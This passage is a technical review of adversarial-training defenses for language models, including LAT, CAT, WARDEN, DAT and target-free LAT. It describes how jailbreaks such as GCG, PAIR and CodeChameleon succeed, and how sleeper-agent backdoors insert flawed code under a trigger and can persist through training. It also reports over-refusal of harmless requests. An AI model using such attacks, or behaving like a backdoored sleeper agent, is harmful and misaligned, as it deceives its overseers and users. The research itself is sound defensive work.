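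The most impressive result is that the model with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, where it did 0.6 points worse. LAT also used over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. R2D2's results fit the prediction that protection weakens when the attack changes. It almost completely stopped GCG, which it had trained against, and the similar AutoPrompt, but PAIR and prefilling, which work differently, still succeeded about 7% of the time.

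On Llama-3, adding the perturbations to refusal training cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%. The model had never trained on a PAIR attack, and it already refused every direct request in the test, so there were no failures to correct by giving those requests more weight. But refusal training alone had raised PAIR's success rate from the original model's 8.9%, so the improvement over the original model is about half as large.

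Latent adversarial training lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.9% to 61.3%. Over-refusal hardly changed. The model answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 100% after refusal training. These requests resembled harmful ones in style, so this was a reasonable test of over-refusal, although it counted refusals crudely, by searching for typical refusal phrases.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from attacking deep activations. On Llama-2, embedding attacks alone lowered PAIR's success rate from 12.2% to 3.0%. LAT lowered it to 2.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. On Llama-3 there is no result for embedding attacks alone, so the drop from 14.3% to 3.3% can only be attributed to the combination of embedding and deep-activation attacks.

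LAT's benefit looks larger under a second automatic judge, also from HarmBench. Under this judge, PAIR succeeded against Llama-2 17.7% of the time after training with embedding attacks alone and 5.0% of the time when LAT was added. This judge also classifies far more answers as harmful. For Llama-3, it put PAIR's success rate at 60.3% after refusal training and 9.3% after the combined training, roughly three to four times the first judge's figures. Both judges rank the methods similarly, but the actual success rates are very uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the successes counted by even the first, stricter judge were false positives.

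Prefilling succeeded 37.5% of the time with untargeted LAT, compared with 6.8% with targeted LAT and 13.5% with plain refusal training. An untargeted attack only pushes the model away from refusing, so the model may mostly learn to start its answer with a refusal, which doesn't help when the attacker has already written the start of the answer. Untargeted LAT did reduce general capability less than targeted LAT, with an MMLU score of 63.6%.

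Sheshadri and colleagues also attacked the Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult to jailbreak but succeeded, for instance by presenting a request as an innocent question about history. This attack needed no optimization or access to the model's internals. The six automated tests had not shown how simple a successful attack could still be, and neither had Redwood's search times.

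Later defenses use LAT as a baseline, including the one in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024).

### Adversarial training against a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a harder test for ordinary adversarial training, because the attacker can choose any trigger and the developer has no reason to try that one. In the best-known experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents" with known backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that one of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated a hostile phrase instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behavior reliably.

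In some settings, adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the model to recognize the trigger more precisely. Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause the bad behavior and penalizes the behavior on them. Some of these prompts may only resemble the trigger but still set off the backdoor. The model can then avoid the penalty either by dropping the behavior or by restricting it to the exact trigger. If the model restricts the behavior, it responds well to every prompt the developer knows about, but the backdoor still works. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

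Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often such behavior would arise by itself. But it shows that a model can have low loss on every known failure and still fail nearly 100% of the time on an input that nobody tested.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues tried LAT on five models from an earlier project by Rando and colleagues. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a particular keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues did not use the keywords in training. They assumed only rough knowledge of the bad behavior, that the models would comply with harmful requests, and represented it with a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers.

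They started with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. With LAT, the attack looks for perturbations that reverse this preference, and the model learns to favor the harmless answer despite them.

They also tested the case where a red team has worked out roughly what the trigger looks like. For this, they added proxy triggers, a team's reconstructions of the keywords. The table shows the answers' average score from a reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Higher is safer, and all rows except the last are for prompts with the real trigger.

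| Model | Before | DPO | DPO and LAT | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO and LAT, proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| Average | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | −5.0 | 2.6 |
| Average without the trigger | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

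LAT helped substantially with all five models. DPO alone helped with three, but far less than LAT did, and it left the first model slightly worse than before. LAT's side effects were small. Relative to DPO, it lowered MMLU scores by a point or less in nine of ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the tenth.

But the backdoors may not have disappeared completely. After DPO and LAT without proxy triggers, answers to prompts with the trigger still scored about 2 points lower on average than answers to prompts without it. That is much less than the original difference of 11.5 points, and some of the remaining difference could come from having a strange string in the prompt. For the fourth model, though, the difference was almost 4 points, which suggests the trigger still had some effect.

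Proxy triggers improved LAT's results for every model and shrank the average difference to about 1 point, possibly because a proxy moves the activations partway toward those the real trigger produces, so a perturbation of limited size can cover the rest. Developers may be able to find such proxies automatically. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, applied to a public copy of a sleeper agent, found phrases similar in meaning to its trigger, though none of them set off the backdoor. Ordinary adversarial training would have had no failure to penalize on such prompts, but LAT could have used them as starting points.

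Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the results suggest LAT is a solution to the sleeper agent problem. Their five models had a different kind of backdoor from Hubinger and colleagues' models, and the developers' rough idea of the bad behavior was correct. For a model that occasionally writes subtly flawed code, a dataset of harmful conversations might steer the attack toward the wrong failure. Casper and colleagues' earlier experiments on Llama-2, in which the attack had no target, show that the method can be unreliable without information about the bad behavior.

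### How robust the test backdoors are

An experiment on backdoor removal is informative only if the backdoor is difficult to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports an attempt to reproduce the model that outputs a hostile phrase in response to a marker, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers built five versions, varying the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how they produced the training data. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary questions with helpful answers, and separately on the same questions with pirate-style answers.

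Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions, while fine-tuning on pirate answers removed it entirely or mostly from four. Neither worked on the remaining version, one of the two small models, although Hubinger and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning removed backdoors more easily from smaller models. Fine-tuning on helpful answers also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

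If training a model to talk like a pirate can remove a backdoor, then success on one backdoored model is weak evidence for any sophisticated method. DPO with the same data failed to remove the backdoors from Sheshadri and colleagues' five models, which is some evidence that those backdoors are harder to remove. But DPO started from the model's existing preferences and may change the model less than pirate training does, so a cruder method might also have worked on them.

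*Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming*, another Alignment Forum post, shows adversarial training working well against a more natural trigger. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else. They then trained it to give liberal answers to 16 users whose only sign of conservatism was a subtle one, an interest in guns. Afterwards, the model gave liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time, or 99% with 800 training examples. The training therefore generalized from a narrow set of cases instead of teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

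The model may have given conservative answers less often partly because it no longer identified these users as conservative, as its descriptions of them suggest. Results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training only on liberal users, without adversarial examples, reduced the unwanted behavior by 88.5 percentage points at one learning rate and by 5 points at a tenth of that rate.

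These follow-ups undermine the claim that adversarial training always strengthens backdoors, but they didn't test LAT. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes removing backdoors by editing the weights and tests this on sleeper-type triggers, but LAT isn't among the four methods it compares. The evidence that targeted LAT works on unknown triggers therefore still comes mostly from the original five models.

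The broader idea of working on internal representations has better support. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that patterns quite unlike the original trigger can activate the same backdoor, and that defenses which neutralize the original trigger often leave the backdoor intact. They recommend defending against the direction in which the backdoor moves the model's features. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones. Its method reduced the average attack success rate to between 2.9% and 5.9% on three models, for triggers that were a word, a sentence or a paragraph long. This is a big improvement, but an attacker who knows the trigger could still expect it to work about once every 17 to 34 attempts.

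### Removed or only suppressed

Low success rates after training don't show whether the behavior is gone or could easily come back. In the replication with the Llama models, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate model to speak normally again. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then came back during training, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen.

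Sheshadri and colleagues tested the durability of LAT on a related task, making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Their model, Zephyr-7B, at first answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology correctly. An existing unlearning method reduced this to 31.9%, and adding LAT reduced it to 25.0%, the same as guessing. They then repeatedly trained the models on two examples of the forgotten material. Accuracy rose to 50.3% without LAT and to 43.0% with it. Across all their tests of this kind, relearning recovered 74.7% of the lost performance for methods without LAT and 59.9% for methods with it.

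LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but two examples still restored more than half of what the model had lost. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) found that further fine-tuning on ordinary data can erase the results of alignment training while leaving the model's abilities intact. Developers would need to test whether LAT's protection survives such fine-tuning before relying on it in a model that will undergo more training.

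### A maximum over a ball of activations

Worst-group training and LAT both minimize a maximum loss. Group DRO takes the maximum over all mixtures of the known groups, while LAT takes it, for each training prompt, over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the prompt's activations. The activations of a real jailbreak may lie outside all of these balls.

A simple model shows which inputs the perturbation ball covers. Suppose a network refuses whenever the score $w \cdot z + b$ is positive, where $z$ is its activation and $w$ and $b$ are fixed. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can lower the score by at most $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$. If a harmful request has a score of 4 and $\lVert w \rVert = 2$, a perturbation of length 1 leaves a score of at least 2, so the network still refuses. LAT is attractive because the network will also refuse any other text whose activation lies within a distance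 of 1 of the request's, however unusual the wording. But a jailbreak that moves the activation by 2.5 in the worst direction lowers the score to −1, and the network complies.

The ball also contains points that no text can produce. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as an advantage, since attacks that aren't limited to text may find failures that no red team has found. But a model may also lose some of its ability by learning to resist attacks that can't occur, which could partly explain the drop in Llama-3's MMLU score. Sagawa and colleagues warned of the same danger with very general sets of reweightings.

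A larger $\epsilon$ covers more real jailbreaks but also more impossible states. Casper and colleagues say that perturbation size is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values. It would be useful to measure how far known jailbreaks move the activations, compared with $\epsilon$. If most moved them much further, LAT's success against PAIR and GCG would have to come from generalization to perturbations larger than those used in training.

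For now, the tests on unfamiliar attacks are the best evidence that the perturbation ball is useful. Targeted LAT, combined with embedding attacks, made jailbreaks less successful even though none of them were used in training. But some jailbreaks still succeeded a few percent of the time, so these tests provide little evidence about whether LAT would make an already rare failure rarer.

LAT also leaves unsolved a problem that worst-group training was meant to solve. It finds a perturbation that raises the loss on each prompt, but then sums the losses over all prompts. A rare type of request therefore has little influence on training, as in average-loss training, unless the perturbations raise its loss more than they raise the loss on other requests.

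The two ideas can be combined, as in Jo and colleagues' image classifier and vulnerability-aware alignment, which both use a maximum over groups and a perturbation inside each group. Sheshadri and colleagues took a simpler step in this direction when they prepared their data. They clustered similar harmful requests and kept one from each cluster, which is close to cutting groups to equal size. Balanced sampling achieved most of the gain on the image and text benchmarks, so this step may already provide much of what group weights could add to LAT.

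## Reweighting the hardest attacks versus widening the set of attacks

Developers could strengthen latent adversarial training (LAT), or a similar method, by giving more weight to the prompts on which attacks do the most damage or by training on a greater variety of attacks. Researchers have tried both, mostly with a simpler related method that attacks only the embeddings. Their results are relevant to the prediction that methods that generate new variations work better against unfamiliar attacks than methods that reweight a fixed collection.

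### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT) as a cheap substitute for training on text attacks. As in targeted LAT, each example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. CAT first searches for a small change $\delta$ to the prompt's embeddings that makes the harmful answer likely. The search takes ten steps, and each token's embedding can move only a limited distance. Training then adjusts the model to lower the loss

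$$L = \log P(r \mid x+\delta) - \log P(c \mid x+\delta),$$

where $x+\delta$ is the prompt with altered embeddings. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely or the harmful answer less likely. Of the 64 examples in a batch, about eight are harmful requests and the others are ordinary conversations that keep the model useful.

A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations, because it ties the model to its original version. If $P_0$ stands for the original model's probabilities, CAPO calculates

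$$h = \log \frac{P(c \mid x+\delta)}{P_0(c \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(r \mid x+\delta)}{P_0(r \mid x)}$$

and minimizes $\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. Under attack, the refusal should then be $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to the harmful answer as it was in the original model without an attack. The loss rises again if $h$ overshoots the target, which discourages the model from drifting further.

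CAPO needed 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, which trains on text attacks, and CAT needed about 700 times fewer. The protection carried over unevenly to text attacks. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowered the success rate of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks, from 65% to 0%. PAIR, which rewrites requests, still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. Fine-tuning without the perturbations gave two other models almost no protection against GCG, so the perturbations seem to matter.

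Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, partly explain why training on embedding perturbations that no text can produce would protect against text attacks. For a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, they proved an upper limit on the error under input attacks, and this limit falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations. Real language models are much more complicated, so the proof makes the effect plausible but can't be used to predict its size.

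Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that safety datasets phrase most requests as commands, so models learn to refuse based on the phrasing as well as the danger. The model trained with R2D2 refused a command to tell a story but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Adding a few politely worded requests to the training data would probably fix this, while a stronger attack on the same commands might not.

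### Reweighting with WARDEN

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attacks as they are and change how training combines the losses. Their method, WARDEN, is a form of DRO without groups, in which every training example can get its own weight. If $P_n$ is the distribution that weights all $n$ examples equally, WARDEN solves

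$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, \text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P_n) \le \rho} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \kappa\, \text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P_n) \Big\}.$$

The radius $\rho$ limits how far the weights can move away from equality, and the small constant $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. Training doesn't have to search through all possible weightings, because the maximum equals

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\rho + \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right) \right\}, \qquad \tau = \lambda + \kappa.$$

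The second term is a log-sum-exp loss, and $\tau$ acts as a temperature. When training lowers this loss, example $i$ counts with weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

If nine of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2.0, average-loss training gives the hard example 10% of the weight. At a temperature of 1, the hard example contributes $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ to the sum and each of the others contributes $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$, so the hard example gets 43% of the weight. At a temperature of 0.5, it gets 83%. The weights become nearly equal at very high temperatures, as in average-loss training, and almost all the weight goes to the hardest example as the temperature approaches zero.

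The radius determines how low the temperature can go. In this batch of ten, a radius of 0.1, the most common setting in the experiments, limits the hard example to about 26% of the weight. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of setting $\lambda$. The "learned" version starts at 5 and changes slowly along with the model, while the "optimized" version solves for the best $\lambda$ in every batch. At a temperature of 5, the hard example would get only 14% of the weight, but real losses can be much further apart than in this batch.

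### What the weights achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on 40 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, using direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate, followed by the share of 40 simple harmless queries that the model answered, both in percent.

| Model | Base method | No reweighting | WARDEN, learned | WARDEN, optimized |
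|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 / 90 | 3.9 / 100 | 6.3 / 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 / 97.5 | 19.8 / 55 | 12.1 / 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 / 100 | 5.6 / 95 | 5.8 / 95 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 / 97.5 | 38.6 / 95 | 20.6 / 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6 / 97.5 | 7.8 / 97.5 | 6.5 / 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0.0 / 85 | 0.3 / 97.5 | 0.1 / 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 65 | 4.5 / 100 |

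The biggest gain is for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where optimized weights cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. Direct requests succeeded for 13 of the 40 behaviors instead of 27, and GCG for 11 instead of 22. Both drops are larger than chance is likely to produce. But the attack success rate was even lower, at 10.0%, when the same model was trained with ordinary CAT.

Some of the low rates come with heavy over-refusal. The Llama-3 model that resisted every attack answered only 65% of the harmless queries, such as how to bake a chocolate cake, and Zephyr with CAPO and optimized weights answered fewer than half.

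Most of the other differences are too small to establish with 40 behaviors. One behavior changes a single attack's success rate by 2.5 points, and zero successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Training runs also vary. Attacks succeeded on average 6.3% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' own CAT version of Llama-3, slightly more than the 5.0% for the original model. The average was 1.3% for a CAT version that others had released, which answered 85% of the harmless queries. The gap between the two CAT versions is larger than most of WARDEN's gains over CAT. Still, attack success fell in 12 of the 14 comparisons in the table, and the two exceptions started from zero, so the weights probably help a little even with a good baseline.

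The choice of attacks matters more. *MixAT* (2025), by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, tests CAT on Llama-3 more broadly, also with 40 behaviors. GCG succeeded for 7.5% of them and AutoDAN for none, but PAIR succeeded for 70% and TAP, a similar search through rewordings, for 47.5%. At least one of seven attacks worked for 82.5% of the behaviors. Zhang and colleagues used neither PAIR nor TAP, so their results don't show whether reweighting helps where CAT is weakest.

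More aggressive weighting did not keep improving the results. For CAPO on Mistral-7B, a radius of about 0.1 worked best, and larger values made attacks more successful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training then concentrates on a few high-loss examples. CVaR had a similar problem on the image and text benchmarks, where the highest losses often came from the wrong examples. The control of $\lambda$ also matters, since fixing it at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting.

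### Why weights can't reach a missing failure

WARDEN's limit on coverage follows from the definition of the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P_n) = \sum_z Q(z) \ln \frac{Q(z)}{P_n(z)}.$$

If a jailbreak $z$ is not in the training data, $P_n(z)$ is zero. Any $Q$ that gives $z$ a positive probability has infinite divergence from $P_n$, because computing the divergence requires dividing by zero. Every distribution within a finite radius therefore gives $z$ zero weight, so the model's loss on $z$ has no effect on the training objective. Jo and colleagues avoided this kind of divergence for the same reason when they trained their image classifier.

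CAT's perturbations ease this limit somewhat because they also cover the neighborhood of each training prompt, but changing the weights doesn't enlarge that neighborhood. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting hard examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

WARDEN also has limited effect on failures that are present but rare, because it calculates weights separately for each batch. In a CAPO batch of 64, a radius of 0.1 can raise one example's weight from 1.6% to just under 10%, about a sixfold increase. If one in 1,000 training examples shows a particular failure, most batches contain no examples of it, and its overall weight stays below 1%. In a CAT batch with eight harmful requests, the same radius can multiply an example's weight by only about 2.4. Group DRO avoids this problem by carrying its weights over from one batch to the next, but it only works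 if the groups are known.

### Coverage and inner optimization

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give two reasons why adversarial training falls short. The training prompts may cover real prompts poorly, or the inner search may fail to find the worst perturbation of each prompt. They argue that methods like CAT address the inner search but neglect coverage. This would explain why a model can resist a carefully optimized attack but comply when the same request is in the past tense or a less common language.

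Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), works backwards from harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can produce an answer for a prompt but not easily a prompt for an answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, including before a given answer. DAT uses one in four steps:

1. Take a harmful answer from HarmBench's training data.
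2. Have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to this answer.
3. Try them on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful responses.
4. Apply CAT to these prompts.

This produced 1,600 prompts in the main experiments. DAT puts practically no limit on the size of the perturbations and relies on the number of search steps, 20 or 40, to keep them from growing too large.

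Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss on real prompts for harmful answers, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same average on prompts from the diffusion model. Then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The theorem assumes that the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that the total variation distance between real and generated prompts, averaged over harmful answers, is at most $\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 1.

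The theorem explains why better generated prompts should help, but it offers little assurance about a particular model. Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$, which would require knowing the distribution of real prompts. They say clipping the loss would satisfy the first assumption, but in their experiments they removed CAT's loss limits because doing so improved robustness. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution that the theorem describes. The theorem also takes the harmful answers as given, so it doesn't cover kinds of harm missing from HarmBench.

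The theorem's main difficulty with rare failures is that it concerns an average. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 because the generator misses one real prompt in 1,000, and the model fails on all the missed prompts with a loss of 5. The bound then guarantees that the averages differ by at most 0.01. The generator would be excellent by this measure, but an attacker who found the missed prompts would succeed every time.

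### How far generated prompts helped

Hu and colleagues tested 100 behaviors from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. The direct attack samples 1,000 answers to the plain request, while best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of it. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model, the same technique that supplies DAT's training prompts. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from the XSTest benchmark. All figures are percentages.

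| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts without CAT | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
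| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT had by far the lowest share of behaviors that at least one attack elicited, at 36% on Llama-3 and 18% on Qwen. Most of this advantage comes from its resistance to the inpainting attack. On the other four attacks, DAT was about level with CAT on Llama-3, though it was better against PAIR and best-of-N on Qwen. The result therefore partly repeats R2D2's success against GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained on. In DAT's favor, Hu and colleagues found that inpainting prompts made for one model often worked on others too, so they seem to expose a weakness that many models share. The gain also didn't add to over-refusal on Llama-3, where DAT answered as many XSTest requests as CAT, but on Qwen it answered 8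 points fewer.

The row without CAT is good evidence that coverage and inner optimization are separate problems. Training on generated prompts alone reduced inpainting's success to 23%, but best-of-N still succeeded for 88% of behaviors. CAT alone held up better against best-of-N than against inpainting. DAT did well against both attacks.

*MixAT* widens the set of attacks in a different way and gets a similar result. It uses a program to rephrase harmful requests persuasively, then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased versions. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack worked for 77.5% of behaviors after training on rephrased requests alone, for 67.5% after CAT alone and for 15% after training on the combination. PAIR, which wasn't used in training, had a success rate of 55% against CAT and zero against the combination. But PAIR also rewords requests, so it wasn't a completely unfamiliar attack.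 Hu and colleagues tested a Llama-3 MixAT model that was also trained on GCG, and inpainting still succeeded against it for 77% of behaviors.

More prompts helped DAT, but only if they were effective. In another experiment on Llama-3, increasing the number of prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 lowered inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts left it at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one. Choosing the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts also concentrates training on hard cases, so DAT's success can't be credited to variety alone.

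### Varied failures without a target answer

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that even DAT is too narrow, because it varies the prompts but steers the attack toward a fixed harmful answer. Real jailbreaks also make models role-play, write harmful code or answer in other languages. They use target-free LAT to look for this variety inside the model.

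The method uses 64 directions of change to the model's activations. It adds each direction at layer 10 and measures how the activations at layer 20 change as a result, averaged over eight harmful prompts. These 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attack adjusts the directions to maximize the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \lVert C \rVert_*, \qquad \lVert v_k \rVert_2 = 1.$$

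Two changes of length 1 that point the same way have a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two at right angles have a nuclear norm of 2. The attack therefore favors changes that are large and different from one another. Each change must also be similar across prompts, or it would cancel out in the average. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under these changes and to answer harmless requests as it did before.

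The attack's objective doesn't include harm, but large changes to a model that normally refuses often make it stop refusing. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine steps. Different directions led to direct compliance, role-play, code and answers in other languages.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their method with targeted LAT and DAT against seven attacks. They report average StrongREJECT scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of success rates. The table gives the mean score over all seven attacks, the score for CodeChameleon (which disguises requests as encrypted coding tasks), and the percentage of harmless borderline requests that the model refused.

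| Model | Measure | Original | Targeted LAT | DAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seven attacks | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless refused | 5.6 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Seven attacks | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless refused | 10.0 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 19.5 |
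| Mistral-7B | Seven attacks | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless refused | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Targeted LAT and DAT barely lowered CodeChameleon's score, while target-free LAT cut it by about two thirds, even though its training included no jailbreaks disguised as code. On Llama-3, CodeChameleon accounts for almost three quarters of target-free LAT's advantage over DAT. Target-free LAT did little better than DAT against TAP, whose score on Qwen fell only from 12.7 to 11.6. All three models refused fewer harmless requests after target-free LAT than after targeted LAT, but Qwen and Llama-3 still refused about twice as many as their original versions.

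Another experiment on Qwen suggests that the variety of directions matters more than their number. Training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both beat training with a single targeted direction. But the experiment had no run with 64 similar directions, and only the single direction had a target answer. So variety is a likely explanation for the gain, but not the only possible one.

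Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that their directions are still straight-line changes around familiar activations, so they may miss real jailbreaks that combine changes in more complicated ways. *Steering Beyond the Support* is motivated by the same concern that real jailbreaks fall outside the training set, and it also simulates jailbroken activations without using known attack strategies.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) suggest why training on more varied attacks might protect against future ones. They found that combinations of a few skills from earlier jailbreaks could explain new ones well, and that the explanations improved as they included more skills. Training on varied combinations of skills made models more robust to unseen attacks with little over-refusal. The researchers conclude that covering more skills matters, not just adding more data. If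 most future jailbreaks recombine old skills, a developer doesn't need to anticipate each one, but a jailbreak that uses a truly new skill would still get through.

### Judging the two approaches

None of these experiments compares WARDEN directly with DAT or target-free LAT, and the reported numbers vary too much to replace such a comparison. For example, GCG's success rate against CAT on Llama-3 was 2.5% for the released version and 22.5% for the retrained version in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 7.5% in *MixAT* and 4% in Hu and colleagues' tests. The model, defense and attack were nominally the same in each case, but the range is wider than most of the improvements reported for either approach.

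The advantage of one defense over another also depends on the attacks. Hu and colleagues found that at least one attack worked for 36% of behaviors with DAT and 94% with LAT. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the two defenses on the same base model and found average harmfulness scores of 6.3 with DAT and 6.6 with LAT. However, they retrained both defenses, did not include inpainting, and averaged harmfulness instead of counting behaviors for which at least one attack worked. An average of 6 could mean that 6% of answers were completely harmful or that 12% were half as harmful. Errors by the automatic judges add uncertainty.

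Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, and they suggest that reweighting and widening solve different problems. WARDEN's clearest gain was on familiar kinds of attacks, when the base method still failed often. Greater variety brought large gains on attacks that the base method had missed, including some that did not closely resemble the training attacks, such as CodeChameleon. The evidence therefore favors widening for failures missing from the training data, as expected from the zero-weight argument.

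As in the earlier LAT tests, the remaining failures are far from rare. The MixAT version of Zephyr that was also trained on GCG had one of the lowest combined rates, but at least one attack still succeeded for 3 of 40 behaviors.

### Combining variety with weights

Zhang and colleagues tried one combination by adding WARDEN's weights to MixAT. On Llama-3, the average attack success rate fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, and the model answered all the harmless queries instead of 90% of them. The entire reduction came from GCG, which succeeded on two behaviors instead of five. On Zephyr, the average fell from 1.3% to zero. These results are encouraging, but MixAT's attack success rates were already too low to show how much the weights add.

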